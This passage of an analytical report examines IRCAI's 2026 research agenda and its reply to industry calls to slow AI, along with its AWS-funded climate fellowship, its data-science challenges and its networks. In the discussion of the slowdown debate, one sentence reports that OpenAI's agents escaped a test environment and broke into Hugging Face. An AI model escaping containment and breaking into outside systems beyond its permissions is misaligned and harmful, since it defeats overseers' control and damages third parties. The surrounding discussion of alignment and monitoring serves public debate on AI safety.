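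According to IRCAI (2026), participants in Paris asked for working groups or other practical follow-up between the two sessions, more say for developing countries, and help for those that lack computing power and trained people. They also supported open models and open data with safeguards, a position similar to that of the gender-bias study. IRCAI explains why these themes suit its mission but attributes no proposal to its own representatives, so its account is better evidence that it had access to the discussions than that it influenced them.

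IRCAI launched an academic journal, the *Journal of Artificial Intelligence for Sustainable Development*, in 2024 and published the first issue that autumn. It has since invited papers on AI in the courts and on AI in education, media and culture, and in 2026 it published a special issue on AI, democracy and the public interest. Citations, or use of the papers by officials, would be better measures of the journal's value than the number of issues.

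### The 2026 research agenda and the calls to slow AI

In September 2026 IRCAI announced an international research agenda for "Ethical by Design" AI in response to technology executives who were calling for advanced AI to slow down. On 21 September it argued that the world needs substantially more research into how to develop AI safely, ethically and in the public interest, "not less science".

IRCAI also uses the phrase "ethical by design" in *AI and Ethics*, to mean building ethical principles into all its projects from the start. The centre planned an Ethics Working Group to define the term more precisely, advise on individual projects and check partnerships and funding bids for "ethics washing", the use of ethical language as cover for ordinary business. The principle is fairly clear as a rule for one centre's projects but much harder to apply to the most advanced models, because their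 developers can't reliably predict or control everything the models do.

That difficulty was the main reason for the calls to slow down. IRCAI was probably responding to a series of statements from the leading AI companies that summer. Anthropic called for global coordination in June (Axios, *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*, 2026). On 28 July, employees of the leading companies published "Pacing the Frontier", which asked the US government to help build the tools to slow AI development if that became necessary. According to Fortune (2026), more than 1,200 people signed it, including Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki.

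The signatories believe the leading companies are about to automate AI research. Once AI systems do much of the work of building their successors, they argue, capabilities could improve faster than people learn to understand or control them. A company or country that slowed down alone would fall behind its rivals, so everyone keeps going even if most would prefer a slower pace.

Pachocki went further in an essay in early September, writing that no company had solved alignment (getting AI systems to pursue the goals people intend) or monitoring well enough to keep scaling at full speed for much longer. By then, OpenAI's agents had escaped a test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) also quotes Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic. He put the chance that AI kills everyone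 within a decade at more than 10% and said Anthropic did not yet have a plan to align superintelligence.

"Not less science" is a weak reply to this. The July statement calls for the ability to slow down, and The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* points out that it does not call for a pause. Developing that ability would take a good deal of research, for example on how one country could verify that another had slowed down. Slowing the development of more powerful models would also give safety researchers more time, without requiring anyone to do less safety research.

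The two sides therefore agree that the world needs more safety research, but they seem to differ on whether it can keep up while companies develop more capable models at full speed. IRCAI's argument works if safety research can keep up. But if AI is already accelerating its own development, safety research would have to accelerate at least as much, and extra funding for universities and public institutes is unlikely to achieve that by itself.

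US Treasury secretary Scott Bessent raised a more serious objection to slowing down when he said that China would not pause and might pull ahead. This is a strong argument against the United States stopping alone, but a weaker one against the July statement, which started from the same problem and proposed international coordination to solve it. Bessent would still be right in practice if China refused to take part or if nobody could check that it was keeping its word.

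IRCAI has a stronger case when it asks for research in the public interest. Alex Bores, a member of the New York State Assembly, doubted that the companies meant what they said, because technology firms often call for one thing in public and pay lobbyists to argue for the opposite. He pointed to OpenAI's efforts to weaken or defeat proposals for mandatory outside audits in Massachusetts and other states. If he is right, governments need experts who do not depend on the companies for income or information. IRCAI only partly meets this standard, since Slovenia supports it but Amazon funds some of its work.

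Marko Grobelnik, IRCAI's chief technology officer, has also argued for coordination. After the 2025 AI Action Summit in Paris, he told Slovenian radio that some of AI's consequences were still unclear and that there needed to be "some kind of global agreement" to protect people from the unintended ones. IRCAI's *AI Action Summit 2025 Recap* quotes the interview.

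## Programmes with companies, governments and research networks

Judging by published figures, Amazon's largest commitment to IRCAI's work is the Compute for Climate Fellowship, which gives climate and energy startups free computing power to test an idea. IRCAI runs it with Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud computing business. They announced the programme in July 2023 and had chosen 45 startups by the end of November 2026.

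### How the fellowship works

Each startup can receive up to $200,000 in credits for AWS services only. Over about three months, it uses them to build a proof of concept, a first version that shows whether an idea works. According to IRCAI's *Compute for Climate Fellowship 2026* (2026), the startup's own team builds it with advice from AWS and IRCAI experts, and the startup keeps all the intellectual property. Private companies from any country can apply if they are no more than ten years old.

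Realta Fusion, an American company from the first round, is developing machines that hold plasma, an extremely hot gas, in a magnetic field so that atomic nuclei fuse and release energy. Its engineers need simulations to predict whether the plasma will stay stable. IRCAI's *Compute for Climate Fellowship* explains that such simulations usually require world-class supercomputers, which are in short supply. The fellowship paid for Realta to run them on AWS instead. Cary Forest, the company's co-founder, said nobody had done such intensive plasma simulations in the cloud before.

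It is less clear who picks the winners. IRCAI lists five chairs for 2026: Orlić, Aidan O'Sullivan of University College London (UCL), and three AWS employees. If the chairs decide by vote, the AWS employees have a majority. Applicants must show that their project is innovative, could have global impact and depends on advanced computing. The last requirement is reasonable because computing is the main thing on offer, but it excludes simpler ideas that might cut emissions more.

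In *AWS opens applications for the Compute for Climate Fellowship 2026*, the three AWS chairs, Lucke, Ismail and de Chateauvieux (2026), promise that every project will follow the guidelines of UNESCO's ethical impact assessment, a method for identifying an AI system's risks. Publishing some completed assessments would help outsiders see whether the process ever leads a startup to change its design.

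### Four rounds of startups

| Round | Startups | AWS credits | Winners announced |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 4 | $1 million | March 2024 |
| 2024 | 8 | up to $1.5 million | November 2024 |
| 2025 | 23 | up to $4 million | July 2025 |
| 2026 | 10 | up to $2 million | November 2026 |

The 2023 credit figure comes from AWS's *Funding the future* and the 2025 figure from AWS's *Compute for Climate Fellowship*. The later budgets are upper limits, so the startups may have used less. The 2026 call includes no reason for halving the budget. IRCAI (2026) announced the latest ten winners on 30 November, who will build their projects between January and April 2027.

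The fellowship is much harder to get into than the Global Top 100 seems to have been in 2022. More than 100 startups from 22 countries applied for the eight places in 2024, according to Amazon's *Compute for Climate Fellowship announces eight new startups* (2024), so fewer than 8% succeeded.

In July 2025 IRCAI (2025) named 23 startups, three more than AWS had planned for. Twelve were American and five British. Some of their projects are clearly connected to the climate. Windfall Bio, for example, is using AI to find the conditions in which microbes convert the most methane into products such as fertiliser. Barnwell Bio is building a chatbot about farm animal health, which has a looser connection to the climate.

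Only two of the first 35 fellows are African: Asoba, a South African energy company, and Kenya's Amini, which is building an environmental model for Barbados. IRCAI evidently knows of more African candidates from the Global Top 100, but perhaps few of them need $200,000 worth of computing.

Smartex, a Portuguese company from the 2024 round, has one of the more concrete results. Its cameras monitor fabric on circular knitting machines, and its software detects defects as they appear, so the factory can act before it wastes more cloth. IRCAI credits Smartex with preventing over a million kilograms of fabric waste in three years. But Smartex joined the fellowship only in November 2024, so some, and probably most, of this saving came earlier. The figure also depends on an estimate of how much cloth the factories would otherwise have spoiled, and IRCAI does not explain how that estimate was made.

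The example of Aigen, which makes solar-powered weeding robots, gives a clearer idea of what the fellowship itself contributed. Its chief executive, Kenny Lee, said that AWS's engineers and infrastructure had cut the time needed to develop AI models from weeks to days. If he is right, this is a benefit, but faster development does not by itself reduce emissions. A better test would compare the fellows after a year or two with finalists who narrowly missed a place, and would also count the emissions from the computing.

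### The AI for Equity Challenge

IRCAI and AWS also ran a contest with Zindi, a data science platform that was later named in the Global Top 100. In the first round, in autumn 2024, organisations proposed problems that linked climate, gender and health. Tanzania's Sokoine University of Agriculture won with one problem, and the Kuyesera AI Lab, which is part of the Malawi University of Business and Applied Sciences, won with another. UNICEF was a runner-up. Zindi's users then had about two months to solve the two winning problems.

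Zindi's *AI for Equity Challenge* values the prizes and support at $275,000: $25,000 in cash, $200,000 in AWS credits and technical support, and $50,000 for the estimated value of the competitors' own solutions. Under the rules in IRCAI's *AI FOR EQUITY CHALLENGE*, the winning models belong to the two organisations that set the problems. Each organisation also received $25,000 in credits and help from mentors in putting the models to use.

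The Malawian lab wanted to find buildings that Cyclone Freddy had damaged in 2023. *mwBTFreddy* (Chapuma, Mengezi and colleagues, 2025) describes the lab's data, which consist of paired satellite images from before and after the storm, with each building labelled on a scale from "no damage" to "destroyed". *Thrid place solution* (nymfree, 2025) explains how the third-placed team used one model to find the buildings in the earlier image and another to compare each building before and after the cyclone and grade the damage. The winner, Mark Landry of the United States, used large AI models that can interpret images.

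The Tanzanian task was to predict each hospital's monthly case numbers in 2023 for six diseases, including cholera, typhoid and malaria. According to Zindi's *SUA Outsmarting Outbreaks Challenge*, competitors had case records for 2019 to 2022, climate data, and the locations of toilets, dumpsites and water sources. Yisak Berhanu of Ethiopia won. In Zindi's *Winning solution to SUA Outsmarting Outbreaks Challenge* (2025), he writes that most of the work was preparing the data. For each disease and hospital, he gave the models case numbers from earlier months, summary statistics, and local weather and sanitation data. He trained a separate set of models for each disease and blended their predictions. Some used LightGBM, which builds many small decision trees, each correcting the errors of earlier ones, and others used a simpler linear method.

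The scores may overstate how well such models would work in practice. Zindi supplied climate data up to 2024, so competitors could use the actual weather in the months they were predicting, whereas health officials would have only a forecast. Some competitors also worried about people adjusting their predictions by hand to gain points, and Koleshjr (2025), in *Post Processing Tricks*, asked Zindi to rule on the practice. In the same discussion, a competitor, Krishna_Priya, reported improving a score from 5.89 to 5.87 by multiplying the predictions for intestinal worms by 1.2. Krishna_Priya also pointed out that there was almost no training data on cholera, and that all of it showed zero cases. A model can't learn to predict a cholera outbreak from that data.

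IRCAI (2025) reported that 1,300 "AI builders" from 90 countries had worked on the two problems for a combined 63,000 hours. The 1,300 matches the number of sign-ups, which was 814 for the Tanzanian task and 529 for the Malawian one. But Zindi counts only 395 of the first group as active, and its *Kuyesera AI Disaster Damage and Displacement Challenge* gives 110 for the second. About 500 is therefore a better estimate of the number of entries, and the number of people is lower because some, including Koleshjr, took part in both.

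IRCAI's June 2025 announcement mentions no use of either model in the field, and Berhanu was still offering to help health organisations deploy his. The organisers had provided credits and mentors for deployment. An account of how the two universities used that support would be more useful than the number of hours competitors worked.

### What Amazon gains

Amazon's support lets IRCAI offer much more than it could probably afford on its own. The 2026 credits alone are worth several times the annual budget once reported for the unit behind the centre. The startups get expensive computing and keep their inventions, and the two African universities got custom models they would probably have struggled to commission.

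AWS also benefits. Credits cost it less than their face value because the service is its own. A startup that has built its models and data systems on AWS must then spend time and money to move to a competitor. Even rejected applicants can apply for $5,000 in credits. Lucke's work at AWS includes helping climate startups grow using its cloud technology, and Ismail runs partnership programmes for startups. Their employer has an interest in which applicants will become good customers, though they may well choose on merit.

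The UN connection is useful for publicity too. Amazon's *Compute for Climate Fellowship announces inaugural winners and opens applications for 2024* (2024) ends with a paragraph about UNESCO, although the fellowship's partners are IRCAI and AWS. AWS also paid for a promotional article in Axios, *8 startups join elite climate tech fellowship*. The trade press sometimes gives AWS most of the credit, as in the UKTN headline *UK startups selected for AWS climate tech fellowship revealed* (2025).

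The fellowship is still a reasonable deal for startups, many of which would be paying for cloud computing anyway. The greater risk is to IRCAI's independence, since it advises governments on AI while a major AI supplier pays for some of its most visible programmes. The two partners' interests can also be hard to separate. By 2026 the fellowship's category for sustainable buildings had grown to include data centres. Software that reduces their power and water use would benefit both the climate and AWS, which runs many of them.

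Choosing most of the selection panel from outside AWS would remove much of the concern with few drawbacks. Letting startups spend their grants with any cloud provider would go further, but AWS would then have much less reason to pay. IRCAI's planned Ethics Working Group would be a natural body to review the arrangement.

### NAIXUS and the EU research projects

NAIXUS is IRCAI's network of research centres that apply AI to the SDGs. IRCAI launched it online in May 2022 with two co-founders, Data-Pop Alliance and ELLIS Alicante. ELLIS Alicante's *Global Network of AI Excellence Centres in Sustainable Development* (2022) counted over 30 starting partners, while IRCAI's *NAIXUS NETWORK* lists 27, including IRCAI, the Alan Turing Institute, UNICEF and several African universities. Membership is free for institutions that do research in the field.

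The founders planned shared research agendas, staff exchanges, PhD programmes with companies and a system for measuring progress towards the SDGs. IRCAI cites the success of earlier networks that it and its partners helped set up, which provided about €50 million in funding. But it gives no budget for NAIXUS, and without money for joint projects the members have much less reason to change what they already do.

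In September 2023 the network held two events in Accra, Ghana, during the Deep Learning Indaba, an annual gathering of African AI researchers. At a public workshop, participants discussed bias, privacy and how to build models with little data, according to IRCAI's *Workshop at the Deep Learning Indaba 2023* (2023). IRCAI's *In Person Meeting of the African Members of the NAIXUS Network* (2023) reports that the African members, at their own meeting, set up a working group to draft ethical guidelines for researchers, discussed an academic journal and planned webinars and policy briefs.

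IRCAI launched its journal the following year, and NAIXUS members helped judge the AI for Equity Challenge. No headline on IRCAI's news page since the Accra meeting mentions ethical guidelines or policy briefs from the network. NAIXUS seems to have been more useful so far as a pool of experts than as a research programme.

The EU projects have substantial budgets, which IRCAI shares with other institutions. When it joined RAIDO, a project to build a framework for trustworthy and energy-efficient AI, IRCAI announced that it had secured "9 million funding from the EU". EU projects of this kind usually divide their money among several universities and companies, so the 9 million is very probably the budget of the whole project. The EU publishes each partner's share in its CORDIS database, and the JSI's share would be the right figure for IRCAI.

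IRCAI reported that RAIDO's partners presented three years of work at UCL on 16 November 2026, under the title "AI That Works for People and Planet". The most useful result from a green AI project would be a measurement of how much energy its methods save without reducing the models' accuracy.

IRCAI is a partner in PERISCOPE, a project that has produced two toolkits to help teachers strengthen students' resilience to harmful online content. CTI, the project's Greek partner, developed both toolkits.

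### Officials, teachers and students

According to IRCAI, it has been responsible since May 2025 for AI activities in a digital policy dialogue between the EU and Latin America and the Caribbean. It took part in a high-level meeting in São Paulo that year. In September 2025 over 200 people from both regions met in Antigua, Guatemala, to review progress and discuss new initiatives before their leaders' summit in Colombia.

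From 29 June to 2 July 2026, IRCAI supported a school for Caribbean decision-makers at the University of the West Indies in Kingston, Jamaica. According to IRCAI, it was the third School of Digital Transformation and Innovation in the Caribbean. Such meetings can influence policy, but usually slowly and alongside many other influences. A law or procurement rule that officials traced to what they learned there would be much better evidence of an effect than attendance.

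IRCAI also helped to organise the first International Artificial Intelligence Olympiad in September 2024, which had 90 young participants, and hosted the second in Ljubljana in February 2026, which had 102. Students who reach an international contest are probably already good at the subject, so their scores are a poor measure of what the olympiad taught them. The olympiad may mainly affect students who prepare for it at home, including those who never qualify.

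The centre's work with teachers could reach more people, because a teacher who learns a better way of using AI in lessons can use it with a new class every year. In November 2023 the centre hosted a four-day conference in Ljubljana for teachers from Europe and Asia, partly on AI in education.
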